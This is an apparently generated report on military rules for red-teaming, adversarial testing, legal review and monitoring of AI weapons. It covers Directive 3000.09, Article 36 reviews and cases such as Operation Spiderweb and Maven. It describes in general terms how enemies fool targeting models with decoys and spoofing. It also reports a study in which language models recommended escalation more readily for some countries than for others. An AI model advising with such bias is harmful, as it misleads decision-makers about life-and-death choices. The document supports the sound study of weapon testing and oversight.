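# Military requirements for red-teaming, adversarial testing and continuous monitoring of AI weapons

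## AI in weapons and the military texts that govern it

Armed forces test new weapons before issuing them to troops, and many states also ask lawyers whether their forces could lawfully use them. Both tasks are harder for AI weapons, meaning weapon systems in which a machine-learning component helps to find, identify, select or engage targets. Such a weapon's behaviour depends on its training data and can change with a software update, and an enemy can exploit it in new ways. Some governments now require realistic trials against a capable opponent and monitoring once the weapon is in service. Another technique is red-teaming, in which a group plays the adversary and tries to make the weapon fail. The rules on these practices appear in texts that range from treaties to handbooks and differ widely in authority, so wording that reads like an obligation may not be binding.

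### Three uses of AI in weapons

The most limited use of AI in weapons is recognition software inside a munition that a person has already aimed. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Each drone could then identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, correct its flight path if it lost the radio link, and detonate on impact. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. The Congressional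 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) places some "fire and forget" guided missiles in the same class.

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The usual current example is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and dives on what it finds) deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly use its own sensors and software to select and strike targets where jamming rules out radio control. How well it does so is uncertain. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.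 The first, more cautious statement is safer because the public account of the V2U relies heavily on Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

Outsiders have trouble settling such cases because one drone can fly in several modes. A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone engaging convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which its maker, STM, disputes. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as able to run a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive indicated in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Testers therefore need to know which mode troops will use, and a commander can change the mode without replacing any parts.

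A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to decide on, and does not fire weapons itself. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting, combines sensor and intelligence feeds into one picture and marks possible targets for staff to examine. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, made Maven a program of record, a status that gives software a lasting place in the defence budget.

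Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, which seems to exclude software that only makes proposals. Bondar and Mande argue that the choice of what to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands it, so the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any agent, in a munition or in a command system, that can select and engage targets without a human operator. Read strictly, their definition would still exclude a system like Maven as long as a person really decides. However, they add that it should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include a great deal of planning software. Software outside the definition is exempt from the directive's tests and may undergo only the department's ordinary software checks.

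### Why a trained model differs from ordinary software

A weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks enemy radars. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the US definition. Engineers can build a radar-hunting weapon from written rules, such as "if a signal lies in this frequency band and its pulses repeat at this rate, treat it as a hostile radar and steer towards it." A reviewer can read those rules and work out which signals will trigger an attack.

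To train a model to recognize tanks, engineers collect examples, perhaps many thousands of images in which people have marked the tanks, and run a procedure that adjusts millions of internal numbers until the model's answers match the marks. The finished model takes a new image and returns a score for "tank", and the weapon treats the object as a target if the score passes a threshold. Anyone with access to the model can read its internal numbers, but no single number stands for a turret or a track. Nobody can predict from them everything the weapon will do, especially in scenes unlike the training images.

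The model may also have learned something its makers did not intend. If most of the tank pictures show tanks on dirt roads, the model may rely on the road, score well on other pictures from the same collection, and fail in a city. Retraining changes many of the model's numbers at once, so a version that recognises a new vehicle may do worse on an old one. An enemy who works out which features the model responds to can paint, cover or fake those features.

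Trained models are harder to verify than conventional software, but the difference is one of degree. An engineer can usually trace a fault in ordinary code to particular lines and explain why a correction works, although nobody can list every state of a large program, and such programs have failed in ways that surprised their developers. Most of the evidence about a trained model comes from testing it, so the choice of tests matters a great deal. Many AI weapons combine both kinds of software. Ordinary code can keep a munition inside a boundary or abort the attack after a set time, whatever score the model returns, and engineers can check those limits with traditional methods.

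### The law behind the tests

Three rules of the law of armed conflict recur in every discussion of AI weapons.

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, never at other civilians or at civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
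- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians. They must check the target, choose means that reduce the harm, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out all three, and its Article 36 requires parties to examine whether they could lawfully use a new weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding customary law.

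Test data are most directly relevant to the principle of distinction, because testers can measure how often a model mistakes an ambulance for an armoured carrier. Proportionality requires a commander to judge a particular attack and its military value. An error rate cannot replace that judgement, but the commander needs to know how often the weapon errs.

### Military texts, ranked by their force

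Treaties and customary law take precedence over a defence ministry's own texts. Those texts differ in who signs them and what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Text | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-of-war manual | Government or military lawyers | Usually nobody by itself; the law that it explains binds the state and its forces | Prosecution or state responsibility, if the conduct breaks the underlying law |
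| Policy directive | The minister or deputy minister | The ministry's own offices, services and commands | Refusal of approval, correction by superiors, sometimes discipline |
| Procedural instruction | Senior officials, each in one field | The same bodies, within that field | Audit findings, delay, sometimes discipline |
| Doctrine publication | The chiefs of staff or a single service | Commanders and staffs, with room for judgement | A need to justify the departure; seldom a penalty |
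| Guidebook | Any expert office | Nobody, unless an order or a contract adopts it | Nothing |

A military "manual" can be a statement of the law of war or a book of procedures. The US *Law of War Manual*, which the Defense Department's General Counsel issues, presents the department's view of the law but does not create law. Some other states issue their law of war manuals as service regulations that soldiers must obey. A US departmental manual, by contrast, sets out procedures for carrying out policy made elsewhere.

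The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets these ranks for the United States. The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025. A directive sets policy and assigns responsibilities, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs it. It may not contain procedures and normally may not exceed 12 pages. An instruction comes from a senior official such as an under secretary, covers only that official's field, and may include general procedures. Manuals contain the detailed procedures.

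The page limit could affect Directive 3000.09, which runs to more than 20 pages and devotes a section to testing. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, but no new text appears to have come out by early October. If the department applies its new limits to the next version, much of the testing detail would have to move into an instruction or a manual, which an official below the Deputy Secretary could rewrite. The move is likely but not certain, because the rules allow waivers of the format.

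The Secretary can change how much checking a weapon receives by setting policy in a memorandum, without the formal process, which takes about 160 working days for a new issuance. Pete Hegseth issued such a memorandum for counter-drone weapons on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that it calls for legal reviews within 10 days after reviewers receive the information they need. It also forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

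Guidebooks do not count as Department of Defense issuances. An archived department page of questions and answers lists the recognised types of issuance and treats guides as publications that do not meet the criteria. A programme manager may therefore disregard a guidebook, even if it contains the best technical advice available on testing a model.

Directives and instructions bind the department's own organisations. Rules for the public go into the Code of Federal Regulations. A directive alone therefore does not oblige a manufacturer to test anything, so the government has to write the test into the contract.

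Directive 3000.09 contains no penalty clause. Under US military law, a court-martial can punish a service member who disobeys a lawful general order or regulation, but a provision that only offers guidance may not support a charge. In practice, the sanction is that a weapon without the required approval cannot proceed.

How binding a requirement is depends on its verb. By the usual drafting convention, "shall" marks a duty, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Directive 3000.09 uses "will" and "must" for duties, as in the requirement that systems "will go through" rigorous verification and testing. Certain autonomous weapons need no senior review, and that decision "should" be recorded before development and again before fielding. Some software changes "may require" a new operational test of the whole system, at the discretion of the Pentagon's director of operational testing.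 Some duties are binding but loosely defined. Programmes will use automated testing tools "whenever feasible", and tests must give "sufficient confidence", which the directive does not quantify.

### From requirement to retirement

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need in real conditions. For example, a specification might demand 95 per cent correct identification on an agreed set of images. A model that reaches 96 per cent passes verification, but if the images show summer fields and the troops will fight in snow, that result does not validate the model. A weapon's tested envelope is the set of targets, places, weather, countermeasures and software versions for which test evidence exists.

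In adversarial testing, testers choose conditions or inputs that an enemy might use to make the system fail. Engineers can do this from a script. Red-teaming is adversarial testing by a group that plays the enemy and chooses its own methods within agreed limits, so it can find weaknesses that scripted tests miss. Continuous monitoring means collecting and examining performance data once troops have the weapon, and acting when the data cross set thresholds. Its main purpose is to detect drift, a change in performance caused by changes in the surroundings, the enemy or the system.

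Weapon development starts with a requirement, in which military staff state what they need. At this stage they could be obliged to set error limits and name the countermeasures that the weapon must withstand. Without these, testers would later have no standard for failing the weapon.

During design, the contractor gathers data and trains the model, and the programme runs developmental tests as the engineering proceeds. A record of datasets and model versions is easy to keep at this stage but very hard to reconstruct afterwards. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Defense Department instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. The instruction concerns AI tools for programmers, but a weapon programme could keep the same kind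 of record for the model that picks out targets.

A weapon may undergo legal review once or several times. Lawyers who see the design early can still influence it but have little test evidence, while a later review has that evidence at a stage when changes cost more. Rules could require testers to give the lawyers error rates for the uses under review. In operational testing, ordinary users then try a production-like system in realistic conditions, usually under testers who are independent of the programme. A requirement to use a red team fits most naturally at this stage, although attacking the model alone earlier would expose some faults when they are cheaper to fix.

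Fielding a weapon means making it available for operational use. Directive 3000.09 uses the term regardless of how the weapon was procured, so a prototype sent to the front for combat counts as fielded. A rule that applies at fielding could require the programme to tell commanders the range of conditions in which the weapon was tested, and to have monitoring in place before the first mission.

After each update, the earlier stages apply again. The Congressional Research Service reads US policy as requiring new tests after any change to a system's operating state, including changes that result from machine learning. It is hard to decide which changes need a full repeat of the tests and which need only a short check. When a system is retired, rules could require removing old software versions from every unit and keeping test and combat records, which investigators may need years later and the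 designers of a successor will want.

Programmes seldom follow this order exactly, and in wartime they move through it faster. According to CSIS's paper, Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month. At that pace, an update may reach the front while testers are still working on the previous version.

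## How states review new weapons for legality

Most rules on testing come from individual defence ministries, but the duty to check whether a new weapon is lawful comes from a treaty. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The review covers the protocol and every other rule of international law that binds the state, so it may have to consider human rights or environmental law as well as the law of armed conflict.

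Article 36 lets each government decide who reviews a weapon and how, and does not require it to publish the result. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, published non-binding advice in Lawand's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006). The guide interprets Article 36 as requiring a standing formal procedure, which other parties to the treaty may ask to see, although they have no right to the findings. Reviewers need to consider only a weapon's normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

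### What counts as a new weapon

Lawand interprets "weapon" broadly. A review should cover whole weapon systems, the tactics and procedures for using them, and equipment bought off the shelf. A weapon is new to a state acquiring it for the first time, even if other armies have used it for decades. An existing weapon may also need another review if it is modified or if the state joins a new treaty.

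A recognition model inside a missile falls within this definition. In a 2017 paper quoted in Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), the Netherlands and Switzerland said that reviewers of a missile have to consider its targeting sensor too. Decision-support systems are harder to classify. Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, counts them as "means of warfare" if they inform targeting. His examples include two Israeli systems, Lavender, which marks suspected members of armed groups as possible targets, and Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures. He thinks both systems need a review even though people make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate does not need one.

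US practice is narrower. Buchan notes that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 Army regulation limits the term "weapon system" to the weapon and the necessary components that directly cause injury or damage. A program that ranks targets for a human officer could therefore go without legal review, and it also appears to fall outside the tests in Directive 3000.09.

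### Whether the duty binds states outside the protocol

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States and Israel have not. One argument that Article 36 binds them anyway is that so many states have accepted it that it has become customary law. Buchan finds two problems with this argument. Few parties appear to carry out reviews, and the United States and Israel, the only non-parties known to do so, avoid describing them as a legal duty. The United States treats its reviews as policy and has stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel has called reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but has not accepted an obligation to conduct them.

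Buchan also counts the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as an earlier review obligation, but its parties only reserved the right to reach an understanding later about future improvements in weapons. This record is weak evidence that Article 36 as written is customary law.

The ICRC argues instead from the duty of all parties to the Geneva Conventions, including the United States and Israel, to "respect and ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. It reasons that a state that may not use unlawful weapons must find out whether its new weapons are lawful. Buchan agrees but thinks the resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, requiring a review only before the weapon reaches the battlefield and only against the law of armed conflict. Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state.

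For AI weapons, the smaller duty would let a government keep lawyers out until engineers had settled the training data and the design. If reviews rest on policy alone, as the United States says its own do, officials can shorten or narrow them without breaking a treaty.

### The steps of a review

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition that uses a camera and a trained model to search for armoured vehicles. Under Lawand's method, reviewers first check whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon. Her list of treaties and customary rules covers poison, chemical and biological weapons, expanding bullets, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and several other weapons. None of these rules concerns AI or autonomy, so the munition would normally pass this step unless one of them applied to its warhead.

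Reviewers then apply the general rules for all weapons. The weapon must not cause combatants superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Its users must be able to direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. It must not cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Lawand also includes proportionality, although commanders normally judge it attack by attack. Before fielding, reviewers can ask only whether forces could use the weapon lawfully in foreseeable situations. For instance, a weapon with a very wide blast would be hard to use lawfully against a target in a town.

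Lawand recommends that reviewers consider the Martens clause if no treaty or customary rule applies. The clause dates from 1899 and keeps people protected by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Buchan disagrees because he thinks state practice supports using the clause only to interpret other rules. The United States told a UN meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. The dispute is especially important for autonomous weapons because some opponents object to a machine deciding to kill a person, however accurate it is, and the Martens clause is the most obvious place in a legal review to consider that objection.

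All these steps depend on evidence, which Lawand groups under four headings:

- **Description:** the design of the weapon, its intended targets and the way it does damage.
- **Performance:** the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates, the area that the weapon covers, and whether its users can control the effects in time and space.
- **Health:** the wounds to expect, the likely death rate and whether doctors could treat the injuries.
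- **Environment:** the type and duration of the damage, and whether anyone could repair it.

For most AI weapons, performance will be the difficult heading on Lawand's list. She wrote before trained models were common in weapons, and the list has no entry for training data. However, she says reviewers should be able to demand more information and order any tests they need.

If the weapon would be unlawful in all circumstances, the state should stop developing or buying it. If it would be unlawful only in some, the reviewers can ask for technical changes or approve it with restrictions, which then go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. In Buchan's example, a reviewer of an autonomous incendiary weapon should forbid its use against people and allow it only against structures, or vehicles with nobody nearby.

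Lawand recommends reviewing a weapon at the design stage, again as it develops, and in any case before the state signs a production or purchase contract. A state that buys a weapon cannot rely on the manufacturer's legal opinion or another government's review, and should obtain the relevant data before it signs. If the weapon uses a trained model, the buyer would need detailed test results and some account of the training data, which a company may not want to hand over.

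Her guide is 20 years old. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) reported that the ICRC was preparing an update. No update appears to have come out by October 2026, and the publication page for the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* still describes the original.

### National practice

The best available count, published by The Strategist in July 2019, puts the number of states known to review new weapons at "fewer than 20". Buchan used the same figure in 2026, but that should not be treated as a new count. SIPRI (2017), a compendium from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the procedures of nine countries. Some governments may review weapons without announcing it, so the true number could be higher. Even so, most of the 170-odd parties to Additional Protocol I have given no public sign of conducting the reviews that Article 36 requires.

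The table shows practice in five countries as Lawand recorded it in 2006. Governments may have changed the details since.

| State | Who decides | Engineers and scientists | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Judge Advocate General, or senior uniformed lawyer, of the military department buying the weapon; the Defense Department's General Counsel can review the opinion | Army developers had to supply data and run experiments when the lawyers asked | Most reports unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests |
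| Australia | The head of the Defence Force Legal Service | Science, health and capability agencies had to give technical help | Freedom-of-information law, with security exemptions |
| Netherlands | A standing committee that the defence minister set up in 1978 | Members from across the ministry; outside experts could join | The procedure; no right of access to reports recorded |
| Norway | The Chief of Defence, on the advice of a committee | The defence research institute and the logistics organisation had seats | The procedure; no right of access to reports recorded |
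| Sweden | A delegation that the government appointed, with appeal to the government | Weapons researchers sat as members | Freedom of the Press Act, with security exemptions |

Sweden and Norway included technical experts in their review bodies, whereas US and Australian lawyers had to ask for technical help. Including experts makes it more likely that someone will notice a missing test, but for an AI weapon the power to order that test is probably more important. The US Army's 1979 regulation was strong in this respect because it required developers to carry out experiments, including studies of wounds, on weapons under review. A 1994 Air Force instruction extended reviews to weapons that the service modified and called for reviews at the earliest possible stage. A 2004 Navy instruction barred the service from acquiring or fielding any weapon without a legal review.

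Less is public about reviews in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The British Ministry of Defence had not released its internal instructions when Lawand wrote. Its 2004 manual describes a review that runs alongside procurement and takes account of likely changes in the law. In a 2016 paper quoted by Buchan, the ministry added that it reviews foreign equipment itself even if the seller's government has already done so. Germany's procurement agency commissioned a manual, published in 2000, of criteria for checking purchases against international law. Lawand does not identify who makes the decision in Germany, and her guide does not cover Switzerland. SIPRI's compendium includes both countries.

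Australia has gone furthest in addressing AI. Its 2024 guide, as Buchan quotes it, extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through acquisition and into service. A separate Australian Department of Defence document, released under freedom-of-information law, requires staff to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point in a weapons project. In the United States, autonomous weapons also come under Directive 3000.09. The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted their 2017 paper to a UN group on autonomous weapons, and in 2022 Britain, Australia, the United States and three other countries proposed good practices to the same group. The Norwegian, Swedish and German texts in Lawand's account date from 2003, 1994 and 2000 respectively, well before trained models became common in weapons.

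### Test results as legal evidence

Lawyers who review a rifle bullet can rely on measurements that stay valid, because one bullet behaves much like the next and the wound it causes does not depend on whether it is fired in a forest or a city. For the loitering munition, they need to know whether its users can direct it at military objectives, which depends on how well the model separates targets from everything else in the place where it is used. They cannot work this out from the design, so they need test results from similar places.

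A single accuracy figure is not enough for a legal review. In a test with 1,000 images, 50 of which show ambulances, a munition's model could make 20 mistakes and still be 98 per cent accurate. If 15 of those mistakes were ambulances labelled as armoured vehicles, it would have misjudged 30 per cent of the ambulances. Lawyers therefore need the errors broken down by type of object and by conditions, and they need to know which software version produced them.

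Buchan describes how such results could lead to a legal decision. In his example, an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but does much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist that reflects this difference. Buchan also quotes participants in a March 2023 expert meeting, who said that users and their legal advisers must know the conditions for which reviewers approved a weapon. For an AI weapon, those conditions should fall within the range covered by testing.

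Good test results are not enough for a legal review, because trained models can still fail in use. Buchan notes that if developers cannot explain why a model gets the right answers, its good record may be partly due to luck. Poor training data can make a model behave unexpectedly in new surroundings, and an enemy can tamper with the software or trick it into mistaking a school bus for a military transport. A system that keeps learning after deployment may also stop behaving as it did in the tests.

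Luck is the least troubling of the four problems if the tests are broad and the testers did not tune the model to them. Armies have long relied on equipment and people whose inner workings they could not fully explain. The other three problems are harder because each can make the test conditions differ from the conditions of use. Buchan says the technical experts must satisfy the lawyers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts cannot, the reviewers may restrict the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control. If those restrictions are not enough, they can refuse approval.

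Legal reviews should also consider results from adversarial testing. Reviewers have to consider only a weapon's normal or expected use, but an army that sends an AI weapon into battle should expect the enemy to try to fool it, for example with a disguised school bus. The exemption for other uses concerns soldiers who misuse a weapon, so a programme could not convincingly use it to keep enemy deception out of the review. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, proposes specialist red teams that would try to trick AI systems into breaking the law of armed conflict before the military fields them.

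Callahan works for Scale AI, a company with a commercial interest in AI testing, and he has more confidence than Buchan in what tests can show. He wants the military to prove that a specific system performs its task lawfully in a specific context. For example, he would test a surveillance system against thousands of ambiguous scenes, such as a convoy of identical commercial pickup trucks of a model that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. This could show how often the system guesses wrong, but more images will not help if nothing visible distinguishes a fighter's truck from a farmer's. It would then be sensible to require, as a legal condition, that forces obtain other intelligence before they attack.

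Proportionality is harder to test. Callahan suggests giving a planning system invented tactical problems and checking whether it offers less harmful options, such as a smaller munition or a different angle of attack, and whether it advises against a strike when the civilian harm would be excessive. The result would depend heavily on who wrote the scenarios and decided what counted as excessive. He also reports a joint project of Scale AI and CSIS that tested several language models on foreign-policy crises. The models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. The project did not measure compliance with the law, but its results are a good reason not to assume that a model that does well in one set of scenarios will do well in another.

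International law sets no acceptable error rate for any of these tests. If tests show that a munition mistakes one ambulance in 200 for an armoured vehicle, a lawyer still has to decide whether and where forces can use it lawfully. Reviewers do not have to be engineers, but Buchan argues that they need to understand the technology well enough to follow training and test results. A commander in the field can in principle review a weapon with a legal adviser, but they would seldom have the knowledge or technical help to review a complex AI system.

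### Reviews by stage and by function

International law does not require any particular method of review, as Sanders and Copeland (2020) note in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, so states are free to adapt theirs to AI. They can, for example, spread the review over the life of the weapon. Buchan thinks a light review is enough while a state is only studying a weapon, and a more intensive one should follow during development. If the weapon passes the intensive review, the last check before it enters service can be shorter.

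The last part of this plan, a short final check, is doubtful for AI weapons because the most realistic evidence comes late, from operational tests. The check makes sense only if it includes those results and the exact software version that the troops will receive. Lawyers who join early can ask for tests of how the weapon responds to ambulances or surrendering soldiers while the programme can still arrange them. They will also be better able to meet short deadlines, such as the ten-day target for US counter-drone reviews.

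Experts disagree over how long the review should continue. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, in a 2023 article that Buchan cites, support reviewing AI weapons throughout their lives, as Australia now intends to do. Buchan believes the law requires a new review only after a material change. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on experience with cyber weapons, which also change over time, to help decide when a learning system should be reviewed again.

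Damian Copeland has proposed another option, which he calls a functional approach. Lawyers list the tasks the weapon performs without a person and work out which rules apply to each. For the loitering munition, recognising a vehicle raises the question of distinction. Choosing one vehicle out of several involves precautions, because one may be parked beside a house. Breaking off an attack relates to the duty to cancel a strike that turns out to be unlawful. Flying to the search area raises fewer legal questions, as long as the munition stays inside its boundary.

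The list gives testers something definite to measure. It also shows where a person still makes the legal judgement, so reviewers can check whether that person will have enough time and information. But testing each function separately can miss faults that combine. A small navigation error could take the munition over a village where nobody has tested its recognition model, even though each function passed on its own. Reviewers who use this method therefore also need tests of the whole weapon on realistic missions.

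The proposals to review weapons by stage and by function are compatible, and neither needs a new treaty. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI had already argued in 2015, in a passage Buchan quotes, that reviewers must consider the environment in which forces intend to use a weapon and can set conditions based on their findings. The newer proposals mostly require money and staff. Lawyers would have to follow a project for years, and testers would have to produce results that answer legal as well as engineering questions.

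### Secret and self-judged reviews

Each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret, and a better review method does not answer the objection to this. Buchan accepts that governments have legitimate security reasons for confidentiality, but he links it to uneven rigour and to doubts about whether some states carry out reviews at all. Outsiders generally cannot tell how often reviewers reject a weapon, what error rates they accept or whether weapons programmes ignore the conditions they set.

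Article 36, a campaign group named after the provision, argues that such decisions must not rest solely with the states thinking of acquiring the weapons. It expects narrow interpretations and inconsistent results, so one country could approve a technology that others consider unacceptable. It also objects that a review examines one weapon at a time, whereas its main worry is a general loss of human control over force. For these reasons it wants international rules, which states are still discussing. An article in The Strategist similarly criticises the Australian government, which appears to regard Article 36 reviews as enough to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the law.

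Some governments have responded by sharing their procedures. Australia has released its guide, and France has recommended that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. Neither step allows an outsider to judge whether a particular review was sound. The United States has shown that states can be more open. When an Army lawyer described its system in 2001, the public could request most of its review reports. Reports on AI weapons will be harder to release, because an enemy who learns that a model fails in fog or confuses two vehicles can exploit that weakness. That is a reason to withhold error rates, but a ministry could still publish how many weapons its lawyers reviewed each year and how many they refused or restricted.

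## What United States rules require

The United States publishes its rules for testing AI weapons but very little about how it applies them. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Defense Department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the reviews in Directive 3000.09. Outsiders can therefore rarely check whether a programme met its obligations.

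The directive is the main text, and the manuals and guidebooks below it contain the test procedures. The president and Congress have authority over the directive, and in 2026 both took steps to change it.

### Testing duties in Directive 3000.09

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, regardless of how the department buys them. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by wire or laser.

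Every weapon within this scope must go through rigorous verification and validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, these measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They must also provide confidence that it will finish an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else break off or go back to the operator for input, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences.

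A trial with a fixed set of decoys would hardly satisfy the word "adaptive", because an enemy who adapts will change a decoy that did not work. However, the directive does not mention red teams or specify who should play the enemy, and the word "practicable" allows testers to leave out countermeasures that they think an enemy could not manage. The definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain, so if a decoy causes a weapon to attack the wrong vehicle, the programme must count that as a failure of the weapon.

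An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Programmes must reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims. The directive states that this does not mean minimising risk by never engaging targets, but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. It mentions minimum thresholds of risk and reliability only as a goal for the under secretary for research and engineering to pursue through research priorities.

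Some duties apply specifically to AI. The military services have to design it to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing", and testers have to verify that it is robust "according to design requirements". The second duty is weak because it is limited to verification, and the design requirements may leave out conditions that troops will meet. Tests also have to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms using new data. The directive requires tests of the AI but does not explain how to perform them, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is half right in describing it as not covering specific testing protocols for AI.

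Under the directive, the service that owns a weapon "will provide for monitoring" after fielding. The stated purpose is to identify when a change in the weapon's design or surroundings calls for more tests, so that it continues to avoid unintended engagements and resist interference. This duty also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. The directive does not require anyone to count a weapon's mistakes in combat.

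### Senior reviews and exemptions

All weapons in scope need testing, but only some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. In a major programme, formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman must all give the second.

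At the first review, the officials look mainly at the design and plans. They must verify that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within set limits and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. Test plans must cover possible enemy action, to a standard that reflects the harm an unintended engagement could cause, so a weapon that could kill many people by mistake should face stricter tests than a small jammer. Lawyers must also have finished a preliminary legal review. Many experts on AI weapons recommend involving lawyers early.

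Before fielding, the officials need evidence that operators understand the weapon and can use it lawfully. The full legal review must be complete, and monitoring must be in place to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, its incoming data and how troops use it. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive's wording on performance is looser. The officials verify that tests "assess" how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, but the directive sets no minimum score. The general duty of "sufficient confidence" still applies, so a weapon with poor results should not pass, though the officials decide which results are too poor.

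A working group helps the senior reviewers and can advise a service on whether a weapon needs senior review. It includes representatives of the department's lawyers, its testing office, its chief AI officer and the Joint Staff. Every member must be a federal employee or an active-duty service member, which keeps out contractors but also independent outside experts.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

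- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision that defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or bases with people on them, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again targeting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

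Any autonomous weapon intended to select and attack people needs both approvals. A drone that can switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes also needs them, even if the service expects to use the autonomous mode rarely, unless another exemption covers it. Drones like those in Operation Spiderweb, whose operators chose the target groups, would probably not need senior review if they had no autonomous mode. Computer vision could still pick which aircraft in a group to hit, so the first exemption covers some weapons that depend heavily on a trained model. Those weapons still have to go through the tests.

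Many automatic guns and interceptors that protect bases from drones would fall under the second exemption. ExecutiveGov reports that the counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 pushes for faster approval of such weapons. If tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers will issue interim or conditional approvals while longer-term paperwork continues. They also have to use test results from another service that has cleared the same configuration or use. Reusing results makes sense if the conditions match, but a model tested in a desert may not have been tested for a port full of fishing boats.

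The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon changes substantially, but it lets the Deputy Secretary waive senior review in urgent cases. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notification of these waivers.

### Human judgement and the Law of War Manual

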